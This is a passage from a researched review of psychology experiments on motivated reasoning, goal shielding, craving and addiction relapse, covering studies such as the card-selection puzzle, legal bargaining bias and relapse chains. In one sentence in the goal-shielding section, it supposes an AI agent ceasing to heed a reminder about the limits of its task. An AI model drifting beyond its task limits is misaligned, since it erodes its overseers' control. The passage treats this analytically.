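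In the first study, 44 students at Cornell University answered questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and learned whether they were "high" or "low" in emotionality. The experimenter then described research on monks and rabbis. She asked some students to test the claim that every man high in emotionality had died early, and the rest to test the same claim about men low in emotionality. Four cards, each representing one of the men, read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death". To test the claim about high emotionality, a student needed to turn over "high" and "late death".

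Eleven of the 24 students whose own type was supposedly doomed chose the right cards (46%), compared with two of the other 20 (10%). In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes such as "all women are bad drivers" and could turn over as many cards as they liked. Of the 31 who tested a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% chose the right cards, compared with 16% of the other 49. In both studies the difference came from whether students chose the card that people usually overlook.

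Dawson and colleagues attribute this to the standard of proof people apply. Someone who likes a claim in effect asks "can I believe this?" and looks for support, while someone who dislikes it asks "must I believe this?" and looks for exceptions. Looking for exceptions helps solve this puzzle. The threatened students had not become better at logic, and Dawson and colleagues do not expect them to do better on later puzzles about letters and numbers. Their thought was more like "this can't be right" than "I should look for a counterexample". Payment gives people a reason to be accurate, but on this puzzle that helped less than wanting a particular claim to be wrong.

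Disbelief alone could have a similar effect, since earlier experiments had found that people do better on the puzzle when they already suspect the rule is false. An emotional student whose emotional grandmother is ninety has a reason to doubt the rule that a calm student may lack. The second study partly addresses this problem. Women know plenty of women, so exceptions to "all women are empathetic" should come to mind about as easily as exceptions to "all women are bad drivers". Yet only 14% of the students who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group chose the right cards, though that was two students out of 14.

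### Taking a side in a dispute

Lawyers tend to think their own cases are strong, but Spamann (2024) points out that this is weak evidence that wanting to win changes their judgement. Lawyers partly choose which side to work for, so an optimistic lawyer may have taken the case because it looked good. Experimenters can rule this out by assigning the sides at random.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues ran an experiment in 1995 using a case about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. The motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000. Two students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and both knew the material was the same. Each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and named a fair settlement from a neutral point of view. They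 then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without agreement cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, which reduced their real payment. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

The experimenters told some students which side they were on before they read the testimony, and told others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The pairs who knew their sides first were further apart, and 28% of them failed to settle, compared with 6% of the pairs who learned their sides afterwards. If wanting to win only made people bargain harder, the timing should not have mattered, because everyone knew their side by the time they bargained. The difference suggests that the wish affected how the students read the evidence. It seems easier to slant one's reading of evidence than an opinion one has already formed.

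The effect may be smaller than those figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Knowing one's side early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and their statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They call the replication successful, which seems generous. More usefully, they found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their side early, as Kunda's theory would predict.

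A simple exercise can shrink the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the accident case to 98 business students, who all knew their side from the start. Before bargaining, half of them read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
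| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the group's earlier work, telling people about the bias had not reduced it. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The bias therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort. The students could see the weaknesses in their cases when someone made them look, but they didn't look unprompted.

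Listing the weaknesses of one's own case does not always reduce bias. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave 468 law students a similar case and assigned each of them to represent one side. Listing weaknesses made their predictions of the court's decision less biased, but not their views of what would be fair. A prediction can turn out wrong, but "fair" is vague enough that students could list weaknesses without changing their view, much as "sensitive" was vague in Dunning's work on self-ratings. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which the exercise did not help at all. Its researchers suspected that lawyers with more invested in the outcome resist the exercise.

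Preparing to argue may well be part of the reason these students' guesses were slanted. A person who is about to argue for the motorcyclist has good reason to read for useful arguments, and will then remember more of them, even without wanting either side to be right. But the students also had a reason to guess the award correctly, and their guesses were still slanted. Larger rewards don't seem to fix this. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, made students prosecutors or defence counsel in a simulated criminal case, and Stark and Milyavsky report that offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce the bias. If preparing to argue is part of the cause, then people do not correct for it when they are paid to be accurate.

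### Seeing a pattern that threatens a shock

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), by Jan Engelmann, Maël Lebreton and colleagues, used a much simpler task than judging a legal case, which people can slant in many ways. Participants saw a blurry pattern of stripes and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand that one of the tilts might bring an electric shock. The shock depended on the pattern, so their answer could not prevent it, and they earned money for answering correctly.

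People were worse at recognizing the tilt that signalled a possible shock. Anxiety alone would not explain this, because a person too nervous to concentrate should make mistakes in both directions. Participants also had no reason to think the dangerous tilt was less common. It is still unclear whether they saw the wrong tilt or just disliked naming the dangerous one.

The bias was greater when the pattern was harder to see, and raising the payment for accuracy did not significantly reduce it. The experiments had more than 1,700 participants in total, and some used losses of money instead of shocks. Across all of them, Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about bad outcomes but not about good ones, such as winning a prize. This is some evidence against the idea that people hold pleasant beliefs because they enjoy anticipation, at least for beliefs that last only a few seconds, and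 it fits better with a wish to escape dread.

These results also limit Byrnes's suggestion that brains have some protection against wishful seeing. A lion in plain view is unambiguous, but when the evidence is faint, wanting a particular answer can bias even a judgement about the slope of some stripes.

### Disagreement without desire

Much of the best-known research on motivated reasoning is about politics, where the evidence is harder to interpret. In a typical experiment, people on both sides of an issue read the same study and judge how good it is. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge found that people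 spent longer on arguments against their views about gun control and affirmative action, and used the time to find fault with those arguments.

In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Ditto and seven colleagues combined 51 similar experiments with more than 18,000 participants in total. Liberals and conservatives both rated information more favourably when it suited their side. The effect was modest but consistent, and nearly the same size in both groups (a correlation of 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives).

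People who want different answers usually also believe different things, and those beliefs alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a study is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good study gets the right answer 80% of the time, and a worthless one 50% of the time. If the study reports that some claim is false, how likely is it that the study is good?

Suppose a woman was 90% sure that the claim was true and thought the study equally likely to be good or worthless. A good study would report against the claim if the claim is true and the study is wrong (0.9 × 0.2), or if the claim is false and the study is right (0.1 × 0.8), which gives a total probability of 0.26. A worthless study would report against it with probability 0.5. After seeing such a report, she should therefore put the probability that the study is good at 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.5), or 34%. For a man who gave the claim only a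 10% chance, the probability that a good study would report against it is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74, so the probability that the study is good is 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.5), or 60%.

| Belief in the claim before | Probability that the study is good | Belief in the claim after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |

The two readers reasoned perfectly from the same report, and neither wanted the claim to be true or false, yet they disagreed about the report's quality by 26 percentage points. People often judge evidence by what they already believe, and they are right to. For example, a cook whose kitchen thermometer reads 300° in a glass of tap water concludes that the thermometer is wrong.

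The extra scrutiny can also be reasonable, because it makes sense to look hardest for a mistake where one is most likely to find it. Edwards and Smith (1996) modeled how prior beliefs lead to this kind of scrutiny. The students with the unwelcome saliva test may also have looked harder for a mistake because they thought the result was likely to be wrong.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pressed this objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Experimenters can randomly assign which study people read, but they can't randomly assign people to a political party. Republicans and Democrats differ in what they already believe and whom they trust, as well as in what they want, so a difference in their ratings could come from any of these. In a 2019 review about climate change, James Druckman and Mary McGrath similarly argued that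 the evidence fits equally well with people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

In the table, both people move slightly towards the study's conclusion. If the woman had read a second, similar study with the opposite result, she would have thought one study poor and the other decent, but the two would have cancelled out and left her still 90% sure. Lord, Ross and Lepper's participants, however, said that their views had become more extreme after reading one study on each side. If they were right, the calculation does not fully explain the change, though people are not very reliable at judging how much they have changed their minds.

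Desire can also shape prior beliefs. Byrnes's reader who looks up fifty stories about violent socialists would afterwards pass any test of unbiased updating, because his wish affected an earlier step, his choice of what to read. An experiment that removes the influence of prior beliefs would miss this effect. The objection therefore shows that the usual political experiment cannot detect the influence of desire, not that there is none.

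Survey answers about politics may not reflect what people believe. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (John Bullock and colleagues, 2015) found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Many of the unpaid answers were apparently a way of showing support for a party. The biased guesses about court awards and stripes are harder to dismiss this way, because people made them when they could earn money for accuracy.

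### Holding prior beliefs still

The middle row of the table suggests how an experiment could avoid the objection. Someone who thinks a claim has exactly a 50% chance of being true should learn nothing about a study's quality from whether it supports the claim. The economist Michael Thaler based an experiment on this idea in *The Fake News Effect* (2024).

Thaler asked roughly a thousand Americans factual questions on divisive subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. For each question, participants gave a number that they thought the correct answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then saw a message saying either that the answer was above their number or that it was below. The message came from a randomly chosen source, either one that always told the truth or one that never did. Participants estimated the chance that their message came from the truthful source.

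Suppose a Republican's middle guess for some crime figure is 60 and a Democrat's is 40. Each sees the message "higher than your guess". The Republican thinks there is a 50% chance that the truth is above 60, so to her, a truthful source and a lying one are equally likely to send this message. It therefore gives her no reason to trust or distrust its source. The same reasoning applies to the Democrat, so both should say there is a 50% chance that the source is truthful. But people trusted a message more when it favoured their own party.

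The method depends on people giving their true median guess. A partisan who privately thinks there is a 60% chance that the true number is more favourable to her party than the one she stated should give a favourable message a 60% chance of being true, even if she is unbiased. Thaler paid people for accurate answers to discourage them from shading their guesses, but someone who isn't used to thinking in probabilities might still shade theirs. Even so, the design is much stronger than asking partisans to rate a study.

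Thaler used the same method in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, with cheerful or gloomy facts about subjects like cancer survival and infant mortality. The more than 1,500 participants trusted good news no more than bad, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the political one. Presumably everyone hopes that more cancer patients survive, but this kind of hope seems to bias reasoning very little, if at all.

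This gives some support to the view, which Hutmacher and colleagues favour, that a wish affects judgement when it bears on a person's identity. But identity can't explain every result, because nobody's identity depends on the tilt of stripes. The people in Engelmann's experiments expected something unpleasant to happen to them, and so did the students with the paper strips. A personal stake may be enough, whether it involves a person's body, money or side. Similarly, Dawson and colleagues found that a grim claim about other people's early deaths did not improve participants' logic.

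Randomly assigning sides also avoids the objection, because people assigned to the motorcyclist and to the driver had the same beliefs on average before they started reading. Randomly choosing which tilt brings the shock avoids it too. Together with Thaler's political result, these experiments are the best evidence that desire itself changes judgement, but they are also the ones in which the effects were moderate or shrank when repeated.

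### Whether ability protects

Being good with numbers may not make people less likely to fool themselves or be fooled by others, since quicker thinkers can try more ways to reach the answer they want. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has long argued that motives can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions (Discover, *What is Motivated Reasoning?*).

Kahan and three colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some of the participants saw results from a made-up trial of a skin cream:

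| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The patients were better off without the cream, since 75% of those who used it got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who did not (107 of 128). At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities and not in others. For some of them, the correct reading was that crime fell with the ban, and for others that it rose.

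People with better numerical skills did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap among less numerate partisans was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, working through the numbers only when they dislike the answer that first seems right.

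That famous finding has not held up well. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues set their methods and analysis in advance and did not clearly reproduce the extra polarization among numerate people. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no such pattern in their 2023 paper, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*.

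The prior-belief objection applies here too. Someone who expects gun bans to reduce crime, and whose first glance at the table suggests that they do, has little reason to calculate further. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), three studies that measured what people already believed about the issue and adjusted for it. Political identity still affected reasoning directly, which gives some support to motivated reasoning. But this effect was no stronger in more sophisticated thinkers. Sophistication instead seemed to strengthen the effect of their existing beliefs.

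Even if the original gap were real, it would not show that able people are more biased. Suppose that everyone checks the table properly 80% of the time when the answer it suggests at first glance is unwelcome and 30% of the time when that answer is welcome, and that anyone who doesn't check gets it wrong. Suppose also that numerate people who check find the right answer 90% of the time, and innumerate people 30% of the time. Numerate people will then be right 72% of the time when the first-glance answer is unwelcome and 27% of the time when it is welcome, a gap of 45 points. Innumerate people will be right 24% and 9% of the time, a gap of 15 points. Both groups are equally biased in when they check, but checking improves numerate people's accuracy more, so the same bias produces a larger gap in their answers.

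The evidence therefore doesn't support the popular claim that cleverness makes motivated reasoning worse, but it also gives little support to the view that cleverness protects against it. In the studies by Tappin and colleagues, political identity affected sophisticated people about as much as others. Professional experience doesn't seem to prevent motivated reasoning either. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement better than the result they got in court. Defendants made this mistake less often, but it cost them much more, an average of $1.14 million. Error rates didn't vary with lawyers' years of experience or the ranking of their law schools. Some of those people may have had good reasons to gamble on a trial, and a bad result doesn't prove that the forecast was biased.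 But if practice cured overconfidence, one would expect experienced lawyers to have lower error rates.

A person's style of thinking may matter more than their ability. Stark and Milyavsky measured how much their law students disliked ambiguity and wanted a definite answer of any kind. Those with a stronger need for an answer were more biased towards their assigned side in predicting the court's decision and in judging what was fair. This fits Kruglanski's idea that thinking "freezes" into a conclusion, since someone uncomfortable with an open question will settle on an answer sooner, and a convenient answer is often the first to come to mind.

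### From a single answer to a course of action

Nearly all these experiments end with one judgement made within minutes, such as a judged tilt, a choice of two cards or an estimated percentage. They are evidence that wishes bias judgement, but they leave open whether a wish can organize what someone does over several hours.

Biased judgements had consequences in bargaining experiments. In a simulated labour dispute in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), negotiators who failed to agree went on strike, at a cost to both sides. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome differed more. Giving negotiators more background about the dispute made the bias worse, presumably because each side had more information to choose from.

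The bias damaged the plans that people in these disputes were making. A student playing the motorcyclist, for example, might be sure that the judge will award $50,000 and refuse to settle for $30,000. After half an hour without agreement, she receives the judge's $30,560 minus $25,000 in legal fees. That leaves her with $5,560, over $24,000 less than the settlement she refused. Her wish for money has made her hopeful about the award. If it had directed her planning instead, she would have found out what the judge was likely to award, listed the weaknesses in her case before her opponent did, and settled in the first five minutes.

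An experiment on recruited planning would need to give people a reason to want some outcome, leave them several days and several ways to bring it about, block one of those ways, and record whether they found another. It would also need to distinguish people who arranged events to suit the wish from those who gave in to it each time an occasion came up. Measuring how far someone misjudges a court award, or how long they stare at a strip of paper, cannot distinguish the two groups.

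## Experiments on how an active goal crowds out others

Goal shielding can keep someone pursuing a goal without any bad reasoning, because nothing that competes with it comes to mind. Psychologists study this by having people pursue one goal and measuring how readily they notice or remember something else.

### Slower to think of other goals

The main evidence for goal shielding comes from six studies in *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002). People first named their goals, such as qualities they wanted to have. The researchers then primed one of these goals by briefly showing a related word, and timed people's responses to words for their other goals. Suppose a student wants to be both educated and fit. If she responds to "fit" more slowly after briefly seeing "educated" than after briefly seeing an unrelated word, the researchers infer that thinking of education made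 fitness harder to bring to mind.

People did respond more slowly, especially when they were more committed to the goal that the first word had activated. The slowing was greater when the other goal served the same larger purpose, and smaller when it would help with the first goal. Someone set on running to get fit would presumably think less readily of swimming, but not of buying running shoes. If so, shielding should make planning less flexible, because a runner who hurts her ankle needs to think of swimming.

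Shah and colleagues thought that people learn to shut out distractions from a goal, according to Veling and van Knippenberg's *Shielding Intentions from Distraction* (2006). Someone who has often had to put parties out of her mind in order to study eventually does so as soon as she thinks of studying. But people can't have practised ignoring every possible distraction, so Veling and van Knippenberg looked for the same effect with an intention formed only minutes earlier.

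In one experiment, 73 students memorized six fruits and six animals, then decided as fast as possible whether strings of letters were words. They also had to press the space bar after any of three of the memorized words, for example peach, melon and mango. They took an average of 698 milliseconds to recognize the other fruits as words, compared with 668 for the animals. Students who slowed down more at the other fruits also tended to press the space bar faster when they had to.

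Veling and van Knippenberg concluded that the students were suppressing the other fruits. But a student might also slow down at "grape" because she is checking whether it was one of her three. *Conflict-Triggered Goal Shielding* (Goschke and Dreisbach, 2008) found that people doing a similar task slowed down at things that resembled the one they were watching for, and attributed the delay to this kind of checking. The extra 30 milliseconds could therefore mean either that the other fruits had become harder to think of or that they had become harder to ignore.

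Ordinary memory might also produce some of the effect. Recalling some members of a category makes the others harder to recall for a while. In *Inhibition in goal systems*, McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues (2008) offered a similar explanation for why goals inhibit one another. If they are right, goal shielding may not require a special process.

### Missing a cue for another intention

The main experiment by Goschke and Dreisbach is more convincing because it counted missed actions instead of small delays. Forty students watched arrows that pointed left, right, up or down and appeared left of, right of, above or below the centre of a screen. Half the students reported which way each arrow pointed, and half reported where it was. All of them also had to press the space bar whenever they saw a cue, which was any arrow below the centre in some blocks and any arrow that pointed down in others.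 Each student saw 36 cues among nearly 1,200 arrows.

On half of the cues, the arrow's direction conflicted with its position, and students missed more of these. The conflict increased misses much more when the cue depended on the feature that students were supposed to ignore, which suggests that they missed cues not only because conflicting arrows are harder and leave less attention for anything else. For example, a student who is reporting direction might see an arrow that points left at the bottom of the screen. To answer "left" she has to disregard its position, which should have reminded her to press the space bar.

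Goschke and Dreisbach describe a trade-off between shielding a goal and monitoring for anything more important. Someone preparing a talk, for example, should ignore most distractions but still notice the smell of fire. In their experiment, students monitored less well at moments when the task required them to ignore something. An AI agent that stops acting on a reminder about the limits of its task might be showing a similar weakness. But the students had no particular desire to report arrows, so when a person or a model forgets a competing instruction in the middle of difficult work, that is poor evidence that a drive is responsible.

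### Before and after a choice

Psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed in 1990 that people are more open to information while they are choosing a goal than after they have chosen it. Doubts help with the choice but get in the way of carrying it out. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) tested this on 46 students in *Mindsets and pre-conscious open-mindedness to incidental information*. The students were told that they could show their true ability to concentrate only on a task that suited them. Twenty-two chose between a "verbal" task and a "spatial" one, while the other 24 were to try both before choosing.

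There was really only one task, counting certain d's in rows of d's and p's. Before half of the rows, an irrelevant word such as "bone" or "flag" appeared for 0.3 seconds. In a surprise memory test afterwards, the students who had not yet chosen were better at recognizing these words.

Those students were told to keep asking themselves whether the task was right for them, so they had a reason to pay attention to everything about it, including the odd words. Two further experiments partly address this problem. Some people thought over an unrelated decision, others planned how to carry one out, and then everyone did the same counting task. The people who had been deliberating again remembered more of the words. Fujita and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deliberating makes people more open, which is a weaker claim than saying that commitment makes people shut things out.

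Commitment also affects which arguments people consider. Fujita and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Shelley Taylor and Gollwitzer in which people who were planning how to carry out a decision thought of points in its favour five times as often as points against it. People who were still deciding gave both sides about equal attention. Someone working out when and how to do something has largely stopped asking whether to do it, so planning can bias judgement even when the plan is sensible.

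### Hunger, pain and craving

Counting d's doesn't matter much to anyone, and stronger states might have much stronger effects. Loewenstein (1996) gave an influential account of such states in *Out of Control*. He calls hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, strong emotion and drug craving "visceral factors". They feel good or, more often, bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants other things. Mild ones are useful, as when sleepiness leads a tired person to go home early. As they intensify, they "crowd out" almost every goal except relieving them.

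On this account, a state such as hunger narrows attention in several ways. People care more about whatever would relieve the state and less about everything else. They become more selfish. They also become more impatient, but only for things connected with the state. A hungry person will take a small meal now over a large one tomorrow, but should be no more impatient than anyone else about money if it can't buy food immediately.

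*A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* tested how selective craving is. Twenty-nine people in treatment for heroin addiction bid between $0 and $15 for snacks and household goods, knowing that one of their bids might be carried out for real. Each person had their own set of 12 items. Some reminded them of using drugs and others didn't, but they found the two kinds about equally desirable. They bid once soon after their daily dose of methadone, a medicine that reduces craving, and once about 24 hours after a dose, when their craving was higher.

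On average, participants bid less for items they associated with drugs, as one might expect of people trying to quit. When their craving was stronger, they bid more for these items but not for the others. Bad moods did not have the same effect. The increase was larger when several units were on offer, as if craving multiplied an item's value instead of adding a fixed amount. If craving raises bids by a fifth, for example, someone who would normally pay $2 for one unit and $10 for eight will pay $2.40 and $12.

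This supports the idea that craving is selective, but it doesn't show crowding out, which would require people to lose interest in the unrelated goods. The main change was that they would pay more for the related ones.

The evidence on impatience is also ambiguous. *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* (Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, 2002) found that patients who were short of their medication became more impatient for money as well as for heroin. Because money can buy heroin, this result doesn't necessarily contradict Loewenstein, who was one of the researchers.

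Other studies have found smaller effects or none. Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016), in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, showed people arousing pictures and found a negligible effect on their arithmetic, impatience and choice of snacks, although looking at a picture is a much weaker stimulus than going a day without food. In 2006 Peter Ditto, who ran the saliva-strip experiments, and his colleagues reported that tempting food made people take more risks. Orquin, Christensen and Lagerkvist (2020), in *A meta-analytical and experimental examination of blood glucose effects on decision making*, note that a 2018 replication found no such effect. They also combined the available studies of blood sugar and found that people with low levels took more risks to get food but, on average, no more risks for other rewards. That pattern is more consistent with a narrow change in what people want than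 with a general loss of control.

### Craving as imagination

*Imaginary relish and exquisite torture* (Kavanagh, Andrade and May, 2005) explains how a craving might take over someone's thinking. Suppose a smoker sitting in a lecture sees a lighter on the next desk. The thought "I need a cigarette" seems to come from nowhere. She may forget it at once, but if it is pleasant enough, she elaborates it, mostly by imagining the taste, smell and feel of smoking. This is enjoyable at first, but then she notices the contrast between the imagined cigarette and the lecture. That contrast is unpleasant and keeps her mind on smoking.

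In *Elaborated Intrusion theory*, Andrade, May and colleagues report that one smoker told them his imagined cigarettes were always perfect, and better than the ones he went on to smoke. They also describe a study of flight crews whose craving to smoke depended more on how soon they would land than on how long ago they had taken off. If the craving came simply from a lack of nicotine, the time since take-off would have mattered more.

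Imagining things uses working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about. The theory therefore predicts that a craving will interfere with other tasks that need mental pictures. *The selective impact of chocolate craving* tested this on 96 female students. Some went without chocolate for 24 hours and then took memory tests with chocolate in front of them. They did worse than the others at remembering a sequence of locations, but no worse at remembering strings of digits.

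Results for smoking are less consistent. *Why Is Working Memory Performance Unstable* reviews several studies in which smokers' working memory was worse after 12 hours or more without a cigarette, and others in which it was not. In one of these studies, smoking seemed to affect memory for words but not for positions, the opposite of the chocolate result. Smokers who abstain are also in nicotine withdrawal, which might impair memory whether or not they are thinking about cigarettes.

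If craving and thinking compete for the same resource, hard thinking should also weaken craving. *Derailing the streetcar named desire* (2016) reports a field study in which 63 train passengers chose a three-course meal from a menu. Passengers who said food tempted them easily then felt more desire for it than the others did and more often picked a high-calorie reward. These differences disappeared among passengers who did word puzzles after reading the menu.

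These results suggest that a craving interferes with a person's general abilities more than it directs them toward satisfying the craving. While a smoker is imagining a cigarette, she has less working memory for any complicated task, including a complicated plan to get one. The theory still allows for simple plans, since Andrade and colleagues include thoughts like "I can stop at a bar on my way home", which is a one-step plan, among the ways people elaborate a desire.

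### Temptation that strengthens restraint

Most desires don't take over. Andrade and colleagues cite a survey in which people felt some desire during about half their waking hours. Half those desires conflicted with another goal, and people often tried to resist.

A temptation can even help people stick to the goal it threatens. In 2003 Ayelet Fishbach, Ronald Friedman and Arie Kruglanski found that, in people who wanted to diet, cues such as chocolate brought the goal of losing weight to mind as effectively as cues about dieting and fitness. A year earlier, Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski had reported that one goal inhibits others. The two findings are compatible if dieters have learned to treat chocolate as a warning, so that seeing it activates the goal of dieting, which then suppresses the temptation.

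Not everyone learns this. In-Mind's *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments* compares Fishbach's finding with a rival theory that the smell of pizza makes dieters think about the pleasure of eating and inhibits their goal of dieting. The rival theory was meant to explain why dieters often fail, and Fishbach's to explain why some succeed, so both may be right about different people.

Loran Nordgren and Eileen Chou wanted to reconcile research in which temptation distorts thinking with research in which it prompts self-control. They argued that the same person can reason for or against giving in, depending on their state when they start to reason. Someone who is calm thinks of reasons to resist, whereas someone who is already aroused thinks of reasons to give in. The Association for Psychological Science's *Want To Resist Temptation* accordingly passes on the advice not to stop and think,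 because thinking may not help.

People can also plan ahead to shield a long-term goal from cravings and distractions. An if-then plan names a situation and a response to it, for example "if I start thinking about crisps, I will think about something else". *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (2008) reports two experiments in everyday settings, one on dieters who craved junk food and one on athletes with distracting thoughts and feelings. In both, people who made such plans were more likely to reach their goals.

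### How well the methods replicate

Goal priming has a poor record. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people did better on a demanding task after seeing words like "strive" and "attain", as though the words had given them a goal of doing well. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), by Christine Harris and three colleagues, repeated the procedure with 98 people and then with 66, and found no improvement either time. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (2016), by Evan Weingarten and colleagues, combined 133 priming studies and found a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, and a larger one when people valued the goal. But an average of published studies is too high if researchers tend not to publish their failures, and statistical corrections for this are imperfect.

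Reaction-time tasks can also be bad at telling individuals apart. Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner showed in *The reliability paradox* (2018) that this is true of many tasks with a dependable average effect. Such tasks become popular because nearly everyone shows a similar effect, which leaves little real difference between people to measure. Claims about who shields their goals most are therefore less certain than the claim that people shield them at all. The less certain claims include the link Veling and van Knippenberg found between slowing down at some words and pressing the space bar quickly, and Shah and colleagues' finding that shielding varies with anxiety and depression.

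The six studies by Shah and colleagues depend on both priming and reaction times, as does much of Fishbach's evidence that temptations bring diets to mind. Harris's failures to replicate concern a different effect, so they don't refute either set of findings, but they are a reason for caution. The later experiments by Fujita and colleagues rest on a similar assumption, that a frame of mind carries over from one task to an unrelated one.

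Other findings don't depend on hidden influences. Goschke and Dreisbach told students what to look for and counted how often they missed it. In the opioid study, people made bids that could cost them real money, and the if-then experiments measured whether people reached goals in their own lives. These findings are better evidence that goals compete for attention, though the samples of 40 students and 29 patients were small.

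### Attention without a plan

*Consider it done!* found that unfulfilled goals distracted people from other tasks, but that making a specific plan for the goal could eliminate the distraction. The researchers think the drive is then suspended until the time the person has set for it. If so, a goal can be most distracting when the person has no plan for it, and preoccupation is a poor guide to how far ahead someone is thinking.

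The laboratory experiments show that a narrow goal can control what people notice and remember for a few minutes, and that a craving can change what they will pay for a snack that day. None shows a craving leading someone to take a series of steps to satisfy it. The experiments with dieters and athletes involved planning ahead, but the plans served a long-term goal and worked against the craving. Loewenstein's account suggests that an intense craving should make someone a worse planner, because it makes them too impatient for whatever would satisfy it. Yet some people with addictions organize months of their lives around a drug, which a few minutes of narrowed attention can't explain.

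## Case studies and interviews on addiction and fraud

People who live with an addiction for years, or steal from an employer month after month, may still think of themselves as decent. The evidence comes from therapists who review relapses with their patients and criminologists who interview prisoners. It covers much longer periods than the experiments do, but nearly all of it consists of people explaining their own conduct afterwards, often to someone whose opinion of them matters.

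### Small decisions before a relapse

The psychologist Alan Marlatt developed a widely used therapy for preventing relapse. *Clinical Guidelines for Implementing Relapse Prevention Therapy* (Marlatt, Parks and Witkiewitz, 2002) describes how the first drink or dose is often the last link in a chain of events, and asks whether a person can "covertly plan a relapse". *Relapse Prevention* (Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt, 1999) calls the earlier links "apparently irrelevant decisions". Each seems unimportant, but together they lead to a situation that is very hard to resist. For example, someone who has given up alcohol buys a bottle of liquor in case guests stop by. Marlatt suspected that such choices let people drink while avoiding blame, since the drinker can later ask how anyone could expect him to abstain with liquor in the house.

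*CBT – Treating Cocaine Addiction*, a manual for therapists, contains a longer chain. In it, Joe has been off cocaine for several weeks and is driving home from work one evening while his wife is away.

| What Joe does | His reason | What it brings closer |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left instead of right | The left turn is the scenic route | A bar where he used to buy cocaine |
| Stops at the bar | The day is hot and he wants a cola | Alcohol, and reminders of cocaine |
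| Orders a beer, then another | His problem is cocaine, not beer | A longer stay, with less self-control |
| Runs into a friend | The friend "happened" to be there | A gram of cocaine, which he uses |

Therapists tell patients this story and ask them to find the risky decisions. Joe is fictional, but the manual also describes a real patient who relapsed in the neighborhood where his former dealer lived. He remembered thinking earlier that he had to go to the bakery there, but he had not connected the errand with cocaine. His therapist pointed out that "I have to" sounded very much like craving.

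Joe's desire may have shaped his plans for the evening without his knowledge. But he could also have reached the bar without any plan, by giving a slightly biased answer to each small question as it came up, as the woman playing Civilization did. Turning left may have been a little more appealing than turning right, and once he could see the bar, stopping for a cola may have been more appealing than driving on. This explanation fits the manual's advice to patients to interrupt the chain early, before they are close to cocaine and the craving is strong.

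The bottle of liquor is harder to explain this way, because the drinker buys it today and drinks it later. But buying it is a single step, and the thought of having liquor in the house may be attractive enough to prompt it. Several of the other risky choices in the manual are omissions, such as not throwing away crack pipes, not telling the friends they used cocaine with that they have stopped, and not making plans for the weekend. A desire can preserve opportunities to use drugs in this way without any planning about what will follow.

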